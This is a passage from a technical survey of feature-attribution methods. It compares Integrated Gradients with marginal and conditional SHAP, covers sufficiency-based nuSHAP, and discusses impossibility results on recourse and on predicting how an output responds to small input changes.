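Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) give some evidence for this view in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations used as a simple model of chaos. Because they knew the equations, they could apply IG's formula to them as well as to the network. With the average state as the baseline, the network's IG and SHAP scores correlated well with the IG scores from the equations, while gradients and gradient times input formed separate groups. So methods can disagree because they measure different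 quantities, even when each method measures its own quantity well.

Using different baselines can be defended on the grounds that they answer different questions, but only if someone has chosen the question. A zero baseline in a loan model compares the applicant with a person aged zero who has no income, which is rarely what a bank or an applicant wants to know. Even a well-chosen baseline doesn't solve the problems caused by unrealistic points along the path or by a function added to every class score. It also doesn't turn the scores into predictions of what would happen if a feature changed, and impossibility theorems restrict their use for that purpose.

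A very specific baseline can also determine in advance which features can get a nonzero score. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes comparing a patient with a version of the same patient without the disease. If the two differ only in the diseased features, IG gives nonzero scores only to those features, which the paper calls a perfect attribution. But the other features score zero because they equal their baseline values, regardless of how the model uses them. If the model relied on a hospital's label in the corner of a scan, this baseline would hide that reliance. An auditor looking for such shortcuts needs a baseline that also differs from the input in the suspicious features.

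## When does SHAP rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one?

SHAP averages over background data, so it doesn't need a single baseline. This average can be taken in two ways, and when features are correlated, one of them gives credit to features the model never uses. The two averages are equal when features are independent, but even then exact SHAP scores can rank a feature first when the prediction would be the same without it.

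### A feature that copies another

Let the model be $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and let $x_2$ always equal $x_1$, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example. At $(1,1)$ the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so SHAP has 1/2 to share out. Conditional SHAP fills in an unknown feature in keeping with the known one, while marginal SHAP fills it in independently:

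| Known features | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\text{conditional: } \phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(1 - \tfrac12) + (1 - 1)\big] = \tfrac14, \qquad \text{marginal: } \phi_1 = \tfrac12,\; \phi_2 = 0 .$$

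When two binary features are always equal and the model uses only one of them, conditional SHAP gives half the credit to the feature the model ignores. Marginal SHAP gives that feature no credit, but it has to run the model on the inputs $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, which never occur.

Adding a third feature turns this tie into a wrong order. If we add $0.4x_3$ to the model, where $x_3$ is also 0 or 1 with equal chance and is independent of the others, the conditional scores at $(1,1,1)$ are $(0.25, 0.25, 0.2)$. The unused copy $x_2$ therefore outranks $x_3$, which the model uses. The marginal scores are $(0.5, 0, 0.2)$, which correctly place $x_3$ above $x_2$.

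Conditional SHAP can even give the highest attribution to a feature the model doesn't use. Suppose a model adds a customer's card debt and loan debt, which are independent, and the data also include total debt, which the model doesn't use. For a customer whose card debt and loan debt are each 1 above average, conditional SHAP gives 0.5 to each of them and 1 to the total. The total gets more because it is enough to work out the prediction by itself, and neither part is.

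Janzing and colleagues explain that Shapley's theorem guarantees a score of zero only to a feature that never changes $v$, the expected output given the known features. Under the conditional definition, $x_2$ changes $v$ even though it never changes $f$, so its nonzero score doesn't contradict the theorem.

### The argument for marginal SHAP

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version of SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee used only as an approximation, is the correct one, and that trying to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates makes it worse.

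Their argument is causal. They separate a person's real features from the numbers that someone types into the model. Real features may influence each other in complicated ways, but the output depends only on the typed numbers. To find the effect of some inputs, we set them to chosen values and leave the rest with their natural distribution. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" means setting a value instead of observing it,

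$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

which is the marginal definition. We don't need to know how the real features cause one another, because setting an input by hand breaks its ties to the others.

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone measurements of human activity. They defined a feature's true attribution as its weight times its distance from its mean, which is the formula for marginal SHAP in a linear model. Marginal SHAP came closer to this value than conditional SHAP did. The experiment therefore shows how far conditional SHAP departs from the marginal formula, but not which version a user should choose.

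Sundararajan and Najmi also raise a practical objection to conditional SHAP, which is that it is very sensitive to sparse data. If we estimate the conditional averages directly from a table in which every income and every blood pressure reading is unique, any one value identifies a single row. The expected output then equals the model's prediction for that row as soon as the first feature is known, whichever feature that is. All features therefore get equal scores, whatever the model does. Avoiding this requires a second model of how the features depend on each other, and any error in that model affects the scores.

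### The argument for conditional SHAP

The main weakness of marginal SHAP is that it evaluates the model on impossible inputs. In the copied-feature example, the models $f = x_1$ and $h = x_2$ agree on every input that can occur, yet marginal SHAP gives $(1/2, 0)$ for $f$ and $(0, 1/2)$ for $h$. Conditional SHAP gives $(1/4, 1/4)$ for both. Marginal scores are necessary for finding out which column the network uses. Conditional scores may be more suitable for studying the relationship it has learned, because they don't depend on which of two identical columns it learned to use.

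*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dataset with a constructed feature $x_3 = x_1x_2$. When marginal SHAP replaces $x_3$, it almost always breaks this equation, so it relies on the model's extrapolations to inputs unlike any in the training data. The paper also cites work by Slack and colleagues, who exploited this to hide discrimination. Their models discriminated on real inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so the SHAP scores looked fair.

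Kumar and colleagues don't recommend conditional SHAP either, and call the choice a "catch-22". They object that conditional scores depend on which features we list. In the example with $0.4x_3$, without the copy, $x_1$ gets 0.5 and $x_3$ gets 0.2. With one copy, $x_1$ and the copy get 0.25 each, still ahead of $x_3$. With two copies, the three identical features get about 0.17 each and $x_3$ comes first, although the model has not changed.

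Adding a copy of one feature can also change the score of an unrelated feature. Suppose the model is the product $AB$ of two independent yes/no features. At $(1,1)$, each scores 0.375. If we list an exact copy of $B$ as a third feature, $A$ rises to about 0.417 while $B$ and its copy get 0.167 each, so $A$ now ranks well above $B$. Kumar and colleagues point out that in a fairness audit where $B$ is a sensitive trait and its copy is not, two auditors with different feature lists would report different scores for the same model.

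### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither version is right in general. They study linear models, where it is easy to see how correlation moves credit around. Take $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, where all three features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and only $x_2$ and $x_3$ are correlated, with correlation $\rho$. Marginal SHAP gives $(1, 2, 3)$ for any $\rho$. The conditional scores work out as

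$$\phi_1 = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = 2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}, \qquad \phi_3 = 3 - \tfrac{\rho}{2},$$

so the two correlated features approach 2.5 each as $\rho$ approaches 1.

Chen and colleagues found the same thing with real health data. They trained a linear model on 25,535 people from a US survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index a score of zero, while conditional SHAP gave it some importance and lowered the scores of the other features. Conditional SHAP could therefore help an auditor who suspects that a model relies on race through stand-ins after its developers removed race from the inputs, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple analysis of correlations can also find stand-ins.

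Chen and colleagues then tested both versions on two tasks. In the first, a logistic regression predicted which borrowers on a lending site would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each version of SHAP and set up to ten of them, in that order, to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because the log-odds of a logistic regression are linear in the features. A feature's marginal score is therefore exactly how much the log-odds fall when we set that feature to its mean.

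The second task was to find which genes determine the response to a cancer drug. The researchers took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated the response from 40 genes chosen at random out of 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model trained with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. At every cutoff in the ranked list, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did. A lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and the one it keeps may not be the true cause. Marginal SHAP assigns zero to the dropped genes, while conditional SHAP assigns them part of the kept gene's attribution.

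Conditional SHAP gives credit to a harmless gene that is merely correlated with a causal one, so it can't be used to identify causes. That is acceptable in a shortlist for laboratory tests, where missing a causal gene may be worse than testing a harmless one. Changing the model can also spread credit among correlated genes. Chen and colleagues found that even marginal SHAP scores reflect the correlations when the model is an elastic net, because its penalty spreads weight over correlated genes.

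Other researchers have proposed versions that use more information. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) lets users drop the requirement of equal treatment and, for example, average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. In the copied-feature example, whichever feature is the cause then comes first and gets the whole 1/2, even if it is $x_2$, which the model doesn't use. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the orders but replaces observing a feature with setting it in the real world. When a hidden common cause produces the correlation, the result equals marginal SHAP. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) uses both the model's output and the probability of each input, and guarantees zero credit only to a feature that affects neither. All three can give credit to an unused feature, and the first two also require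 causal knowledge that users often lack.

Researchers still disagree about whether SHAP should use conditional or marginal Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while common software such as Kernel SHAP computes the marginal version. A published SHAP ranking is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know which version produced it.

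### A zero score for the feature that settles the prediction

A separate criticism concerns cases where all features are independent, so marginal and conditional SHAP are equal. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) stress that they object to the exact SHAP scores, not to errors in software estimates of them.

The simplest case comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*. It is a family of models with two yes/no features and an adjustable number $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the outputs are

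| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four inputs are equally likely, and we want to explain the output of 1 at $(1,1)$. When $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1 whatever $x_2$ is. If we know only that $x_2 = 1$, the output could be 1 or 2.

The average output is 1/2. It becomes 1 if we know $x_1$, 3/2 if we know $x_2$, and 1 if we know both. So

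$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1 - \tfrac12) + (1 - \tfrac32)\big] = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(\tfrac32 - \tfrac12) + (1 - 1)\big] = \tfrac12 .$$

SHAP gives nothing to the feature that settles the prediction and everything to the one that makes no difference to it.

### Relevance as the critics define it

To say in general which features matter for a prediction, the critics use a definition from logic. A set $S$ of features is sufficient for the prediction at an input $v$ if

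$$f(x) = f(v) \quad \text{for every possible input } x \text{ with } x_S = v_S .$$

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set from which we can't remove any feature without losing sufficiency. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. In the table above, the only abductive explanation is $\{x_1\}$, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. For models with numerical outputs, we can relax sufficiency so that the output only has to stay within a small tolerance of $f(v)$.

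A prediction can have several abductive explanations. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give the rule "if $x_1$ is 1, return $x_2$; otherwise return $x_3$". At $(1,1,1)$ the output is 1, and the abductive explanations are $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$, so all three features are relevant. At $(1,0,1)$ the output is 0, and the only abductive explanation is $\{x_1, x_2\}$, so $x_3$ is irrelevant, although the model uses it for other inputs. If all eight inputs are equally likely, the SHAP scores at $(1,0,1)$ are $-1/4$, $-3/8$ and $1/8$. The irrelevant feature has a nonzero score, but it is the smallest in absolute value.

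*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a function for which SHAP ranks an irrelevant feature first. We can think of the function as an alarm that sounds when the system is armed and exactly two of three sensors are on. Suppose the system is armed and all three sensors are on, so the alarm is silent. The three sensor values guarantee silence whether or not the system is armed, and no set of feature values guarantees it without all three, so the armed setting is irrelevant. Yet if all 16 inputs are equally likely, the armed setting has the largest SHAP score, about 0.17, while each sensor scores about −0.12.

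### How far the results extend

Létoffé and colleagues prove that for any number of features from three upwards, there is a yes/no function in which an irrelevant feature has a nonzero SHAP score. With four or more features, there is also one in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score.

They then answer the objection that such functions are artificial because they have only a few possible outputs. One counterexample has two continuous features, each ranging from −1/2 to 3/2, and a continuous output. If $x_1$ is at least 1/2, the output is $x_1$. Otherwise, the output is $x_2 - 2$ if $x_2$ is below 1/2 and $x_2 + 1$ if $x_2$ is at least 1/2. At $(1,1)$, the averages and the scores of 0 and 1/2 are the same as in the small table.

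This function still jumps at $x_1 = 1/2$, so the paper constructs another that is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its output can't change faster than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Researchers often want this property because it limits how much a tiny change to the input can do. On the square where both features lie between 0 and 2, and again with $\alpha = 1/2$, the formula simplifies to

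$$f = \begin{cases} x_1 & x_1 \le 1,\; x_2 \le 1 \\ 3x_1 - 2 & x_1 \ge 1,\; x_2 \le 1 \\ x_1 + 14(x_1 - 1)(x_2 - 1) & x_1 \le 1,\; x_2 \ge 1 \\ 3x_1 - 2 - 2(x_1 - 1)(x_2 - 1) & x_1 \ge 1,\; x_2 \ge 1 . \end{cases}$$

The output is 1 everywhere on the line $x_1 = 1$, so setting $x_1 = 1$ determines it, but the SHAP scores at $(1,1)$ are again 0 for $x_1$ and 1/2 for $x_2$. The function produces these scores because it drops to −14 in the corner $(0,2)$, far from the input we are explaining. The paper also sketches, without giving an explicit formula, how to smooth out the creases with polynomials, which extends the result to functions that we can differentiate as often as we like.

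All of these theorems say that bad cases exist. None of them says how often a trained network is one. They also assume that the features are independent and uniformly distributed, and the scores can change a lot under another distribution. In the small table, if $x_1$ is 1 half the time and $x_2$ is 1 with probability $q$, the scores at $(1,1)$ are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12 - q, \qquad \phi_2 = 1 - q .$$

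The score of $x_1$ is exactly zero only at $q = 1/2$, but $x_2$ is wrongly ranked above $x_1$ whenever $q$ is below 3/4. At $q = 0.9$, $x_1$ scores $-0.4$ and $x_2$ scores $0.1$, so $x_1$ ranks first by absolute value.

### The reply: SHAP explains a difference from the average

The best defence of SHAP is that it is meant to explain why the output for one input differs from the average output, as Janzing and colleagues describe the task, rather than to test sufficiency. In the small table, the prediction is 1 and the average is 1/2. Learning $x_2 = 1$ first raises the expected output from 1/2 to 3/2, because it rules out the −2. It is therefore reasonable to credit $x_2$ when explaining why the prediction is above average.

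SHAP gives $x_1$ a score of zero because its effects in the two orders cancel. Learning $x_1 = 1$ first raises the expected output by 1/2, but learning it after $x_2$ lowers the expected output by 1/2, because it rules out an output of 2.

The alarm is another example. With no inputs known, it sounds with probability 3/16. Whichever one or two sensors we know to be on, learning that the alarm is armed makes it more likely to sound, so being armed gets a positive score even though the alarm is silent. Being armed pushes the output up, but the sensors push it down by more. The signs of the scores show this, but the usual importance ranking hides it by ordering features by absolute value.

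Huang and Marques-Silva partly anticipate this defence in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They acknowledge that some explainers aim to rank features by importance, not to find sufficient sets. But they reply that people read a score of zero as "no contribution", and that a ranking with irrelevant features on top will direct attention to the wrong place. Readers do misinterpret scores this way. For example, the clinical trial study took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect.

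The counterexamples refute a common reading of SHAP but leave its definition intact. A bank that has to name facts that guaranteed a refusal should not take them from a SHAP ranking. An analyst who wants to know why one customer's predicted spending is far above average can use the scores, as long as their signs stay visible. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) goes further and calls for a reassessment of the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. Reassessment is reasonable for conclusions that treat a low score as proof that a feature didn't matter. The theorems give no estimate of how many other conclusions would change.

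### nuSHAP: Shapley values for sufficiency

The critics want to keep Shapley's formula but apply it to a different function. One proposal, in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), uses a function that is 1 for inputs with the same prediction as the one being explained and 0 for all others. In a decision tree with four features, this gave all the credit to the first feature, which ordinary SHAP had scored at zero. The change can't help in the alarm example, because the model's output there is already 0 or 1. The new function is then either the model itself or one minus the model, so the scores may change sign but keep their sizes.

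The same paper also proposed a stricter version, and Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, built a tool called nuSHAP to estimate its scores. The stricter version sets

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

nuSHAP credits a feature when adding it to the known features makes the set sufficient. Political scientists have measured voting power in a similar way since the 1950s, by counting how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In the small table, nuSHAP gives $(1, 0)$. For the silent alarm, it gives each sensor 1/3 and the armed setting zero. In general, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The scores also don't depend on which numbers represent the classes, so the method works for categories such as species, which have no meaningful average.

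nuSHAP estimates the scores by adding features in many random orders. Checking sufficiency over all possible inputs is too slow for a complex model, so nuSHAP checks a sample instead. A set of features counts as sufficient if no example in the sample has the same values for those features but a different prediction. This is fast, but the guarantee covers only the sample. With few examples and many features, a set can look sufficient only because the sample lacks a counterexample.

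Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 50 test cases from each of ten tables of data and on 20 MNIST digits, using the same samples for both tools. Their measure, rank-biased overlap, concentrates on the top of the list. With their settings, it amounts to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{5} 2^{-k}\, o_k ,$$

where $o_k$ is the share of the top $k$ features that the two rankings have in common. Identical rankings score about 0.97, or 0.94 with only four features. For two unrelated rankings of $d$ features, $o_k$ averages $k/d$, which gives the last column here. The overlaps are averages for SHAP features ranked by size.

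| Data | Features | Model | Overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 14 | Logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| corral | 6 | Logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| iris | 4 | Decision tree | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | 6 | Decision tree | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| connect-4 | 42 | Nearest neighbours | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spambase | 57 | Nearest neighbours | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| spectf | 44 | Nearest neighbours | 0.19 | 0.04 |
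| clean1 | 166 | Boosted trees | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| coil2000 | 85 | Boosted trees | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| dna | 180 | Boosted trees | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | 784 | Convolutional network | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two tools' rankings overlap well above chance on all ten tables, and on iris they are nearly identical. The critics' 2026 overview therefore overstates the disagreement when it concludes that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools, although that is true on MNIST, the only dataset in the comparison where the model was a neural network. Still, the top features usually differ, and the overlap varies widely from case to case, ranging from 0.05 to 0.88 on the adult income data. Sampling error in SHAP can't explain the disagreement on the first four datasets, because the experiment used SHAP's exact algorithm there.

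Disagreement with nuSHAP is evidence against a SHAP ranking only if the user cares about sufficiency. For other purposes, nuSHAP can be less useful than SHAP because it treats sufficiency as all or nothing. For example, let $f = 100x_1 + 0.01x_2$ with independent binary features, evaluated at $(1,1)$. Both features are needed to determine the output exactly, so nuSHAP gives each of them 1/2, while SHAP gives them 50 and 0.005. If we allow the output to vary by 0.1, the nuSHAP scores become $(1, 0)$, so the nuSHAP ranking depends on a tolerance the user must choose.

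nuSHAP doesn't settle the dispute about correlated features either. In the copied-feature example, if the sample contains every combination of values, only $x_1$ is sufficient and nuSHAP gives $(1, 0)$. If the sample contains only real cases, $x_1$ and $x_2$ always match, so either one is sufficient and each scores 1/2. The unused copy ties for first place again, as it did under conditional SHAP.

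## Can SHAP or Integrated Gradients show how a prediction responds to a change in a feature?

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that using SHAP or Integrated Gradients to forecast how a model's prediction would respond to a slightly different input can be no better than guessing (posted December 2022; published in PNAS, January 2024). Both methods compare a prediction with a reference, so a large positive score for income does not necessarily mean that earning more would raise a loan applicant's predicted chance of approval.

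### Equal scores, opposite slopes

A feature can get the same attribution in two functions that respond in opposite directions when it changes. The functions $t$ and $3t - 2t^2$ both equal 0 at the baseline $t = 0$ and 1 at the input $t = 1$. With a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, so it is 1 for both functions. But their slopes at the input are 1 and −1. If we raise the feature from 1 to 1.1, the first output rises to 1.1 and the second falls to 0.88.

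The function $t + c\,t(1 - t)$ also gets a score of 1 for every $c$. Its slope at 1 is $1 - c$, so we can produce any slope by choosing $c$.

SHAP has the same weakness, and using both methods together doesn't solve it. The function $-t + 6t^2 - 4t^3$ equals $t$ at 0 and at 1 and has the same average between them. At $t = 1$, IG with a zero baseline therefore scores both functions 1, and SHAP with uniform background data scores both 1/2, but their slopes there are again −1 and 1.

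### The question as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. Suppose we want to know whether a small increase in a feature raises the output. Let $F_1$ be the models for which it does and $F_0$ the models for which it doesn't. We see only the scores $\Phi(f, x)$, and we answer "it rises" with a probability $h(\Phi(f, x))$ between 0 and 1. The quality of this rule $h$ depends on two numbers:

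$$\text{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in F_1} h(\Phi(f, x)), \qquad \text{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in F_0} \big[1 - h(\Phi(f, x))\big].$$

Sensitivity is the chance of recognizing a rise when there is one, and specificity is the chance of recognizing that there is no rise when there is none. The symbol inf means the worst case over all models in the group. Flipping a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 1/2 each, while always answering "it rises" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. For any rule that ignores the scores, sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.

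The theorem applies to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, and it needs two assumptions about the setting:

- The question concerns only the model's behaviour in a neighbourhood of $x$, and the baseline or background data extend beyond that neighbourhood.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either kind of behaviour near $x$ with a compensating change further away.

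ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption easily, because they can represent any continuous function made of finitely many straight pieces. Under these assumptions, every rule $h$ satisfies

$$\text{Sens}(h) + \text{Spec}(h) \le 1 .$$

The last step of the proof uses one model from $F_1$ and one from $F_0$ that have identical scores, like the two functions above. The rule depends only on the scores, so it returns "it rises" with the same probability $p$ for both. Sensitivity is then at most $p$ and specificity at most $1 - p$.

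### Extending the proof to many features

Even with more features, we can't tell from the other scores which model we have. The proof shows this using sums of one-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i)$. For such a sum, IG gives feature $i$ the score $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x_i')$. Marginal SHAP replaces $f_i(x_i')$ with the average of $f_i$ over the background data. Neither score depends on the other functions, so we can change the slope of one $f_i$ at the input and adjust that function elsewhere so that every score stays the same.

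The ranking stays the same too, even when it no longer fits the slopes. At $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, IG gives the scores $(2, 1)$ to both

$$2x_1 + x_2 \quad\text{and}\quad 2(2x_1 - x_1^2) + x_2 .$$

The slopes of the second model are $(0, 1)$, so a small change to its top-ranked feature, $x_1$, has almost no effect. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.02, while raising $x_2$ by the same amount increases it by 0.1.

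The theorem covers marginal SHAP but not conditional SHAP. Conditional SHAP is still an unreliable guide to how a prediction responds to small changes in a feature, because the same examples apply to it when the features are independent.

### Why the gradient escapes, and how far

The plain gradient is linear but not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It distinguishes $t$ from $3t - 2t^2$ because it is the slope. When the slope isn't zero, its sign gives the direction the output moves for a small enough change.

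How small the change must be depends on how quickly the slope varies. At $t = 0.7$, the function $3t - 2t^2$ has a slope of 0.2, which suggests that raising $t$ raises the output. The output rises from 1.12 to a peak of 1.125 at $t = 0.75$, then falls to 1 at $t = 1$. An applicant who relied on the gradient and raised the feature by 0.3 would therefore lower the output.

### How often the sign is wrong

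A worst-case theorem does not establish how common the bad cases are. Bilodeau and colleagues found that, for simple polynomials, the sign of the score is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. For example, let $f(x) = x^2 + bx$ with a zero baseline, and let $x$ be spread evenly between −1 and 1. The IG score is $x^2 + bx$ and the slope is $2x + b$. Their signs differ for half of the inputs when $b$ is 0 or at least 2, and for a quarter when $b = 1$. The rate is between 25% and 50% for every $b$.

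Some of these errors come from how we read the score. When $b$ is large, the function is almost a rising straight line, but inputs below the baseline still get negative scores because their outputs are below the baseline output. Dividing the score by the feature's difference from the baseline corrects this by giving the average slope along the path. In the quadratic example, the correction reduces the error rate to between 0% and 25%, with the maximum still at $b = 1$. The theorem still applies, however, because the feature has the same score and the same difference from the baseline under both $t$ and $3t - 2t^2$.

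### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the problem appears in ordinary trained networks. They used five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each, and evaluated the attribution methods on two tasks. One was recourse, or finding a change to the input that would improve the outcome. The other was identifying spurious features, which influence a model although they shouldn't.

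SHAP and IG were close to chance in almost every case. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. On images, every method was close to chance.

These results matter because the theorem alone might have applied only to functions that training never produces. They also suggest that the theorem isn't the whole explanation, since the gradient failed on images too and the theorem doesn't cover it. One likely reason for that failure is that the slope of an image network changes a lot even when the picture changes modestly.

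### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues instead propose stating the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. Two evaluations are enough to show how a model's output changes when one feature goes from 1 to 1.1 and the others stay fixed. In this case, the output rises for $t$ and falls for $3t - 2t^2$.

More evaluations are needed when several features may change together. For an example with ten features, the paper gives a figure of about 20,000 evaluations to detect a 1% change in the output when features change by 5%. This takes far more compute than running IG, but still little for a small tabular network. However, the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features. Trying just three values of each feature in every combination takes 59,049 evaluations for ten features and about 3.5 billion for twenty. For an image, we would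 have to limit the question to a few regions or directions of change.

Direct querying also shows only how the model responds. If we raise an applicant's income without changing their job or savings, we may be evaluating a combination that no real person has. A real rise in income might also change those features.

More recently, *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea of optimizing for a stated task to ranking the internal parts of a language model. The method trains the scores so that the model keeps a chosen behaviour when only the top $k$ parts run normally and the rest take their values from a different input. Varying $k$ during training produces a single ordering for all sizes. Arora and colleagues point out that the impossibility theorem doesn't constrain their method, because adding a constant to every score leaves the ordering unchanged, so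 the scores don't have to sum to any particular value. Their more important reason is that the user chooses the loss that the ranking minimizes. The ranking is therefore meant for that loss and isn't guaranteed to predict the effect of a small change to the input.

### Each method fits a different set of inputs

The score of 1 for both $t$ and $3t - 2t^2$ is exactly right for another question, namely how much the output would fall if we set the feature to zero. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, generalize this point. They show that eight attribution methods each fit a linear model $g$ to the network $f$ around the input $x_0$:

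$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big].$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input and $\ell$ measures the error of the fit. The methods differ in the loss they use and in which changed inputs they consider:

| Method | Changed inputs |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The input with vanishingly small noise |
| SmoothGrad | The input with noise of a chosen size |
| IG, zero baseline | The input scaled by a number between 0 and 1 |
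| Kernel SHAP, LIME, occlusion | The input with some features set to zero |

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well an explanation fits the model on one set of inputs, its largest error on some other set is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, the distance from $f$ to the nearest model in the simple class $\mathcal{G}$. If $\mathcal{G}$ is linear, this distance is positive for a curved $f$ but zero for a linear one, which a single explanation can fit everywhere. The proof constructs the second set around an input where the explanation has a large error, so it doesn't show that the explanation fails on inputs the user cares about.

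Their experiments do show that two ordinary ways of altering features can favor different attribution methods. They explained 100 predictions of a network that estimates a country's life expectancy from 20 features, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If the ranking is good, this should barely change the prediction. When they set the features to zero, IG, gradient times input, Kernel SHAP, LIME and occlusion did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The results of the IG baseline tests also depended on how the features were altered.

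For continuous features, Han and colleagues recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad or a version of IG without the distance factor, because these return the weights of a linear model, whereas ordinary IG returns each weight times its input. This recommendation agrees with tests by Bilodeau and colleagues, in which gradients and SmoothGrad did better on tabular data. For yes/no features, which can't change by small amounts, Han and colleagues recommend methods that switch features on and off, such as Kernel SHAP.

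### Recourse and robustness can conflict

A different impossibility result, about recourse, covers every attribution method, including the gradient. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) treats an attribution as a direction in which to move. In the paper, a method is recourse sensitive if this direction leads to a good enough outcome whenever the user can reach one by moving at most a distance $\delta$. A method is robust if the attribution changes continuously with the input, so that similar people get similar advice. For some continuous models, no method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

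The function $f(x) = x^2$ is one such model. Suppose users want to raise the output by at least 1 and can move $x$ by up to 2. Users below −0.75 have to move left, users above 0.75 have to move right, and users in between can move either way. To point the first two groups the right way, a continuous attribution must be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75, so it must equal zero somewhere in between. A user at that point gets no direction from the attribution, even though moving either way would reach the goal.

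A more concrete example is an automated check of profile pictures that requires enough contrast between the person and the background. The model squares the difference in average brightness between the two. When they are equally bright, making the background lighter or darker would help, but the gradient is zero for every pixel. In the experiment by Fokkema and colleagues, SHAP, LIME, IG and SmoothGrad all produced flat maps for one rejected picture, and none of the maps showed how to fix it.

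IG can also point the wrong way. For example, with $f(x) = e^{-x^2}$ and a zero baseline, a user at $x = 1.5$ wants to lower the output and can move by 1. The user should move right, because moving left raises the output. But the IG score is about −0.9, and a user who reads the negative sign as a direction would move left.

The conflict disappears for some models. If the acceptable inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the region, every user has a unique nearest acceptable point. The direction to that point gives recourse and changes continuously with the input. Linear classifiers satisfy this condition, but few neural networks do. Fokkema and colleagues argue that recourse should take priority when the two goals conflict, and suggest giving users several directions instead of one.

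### Explanations need limits on the model's complexity

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what a user can learn from an explanation besides the prediction. They start from a class of models that the user considers possible. The prediction at $x_0$ rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation uninformative if, on essentially any finite sample of other inputs, every pattern of predictions that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it. Unlike the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, this definition doesn't require completeness or linearity.

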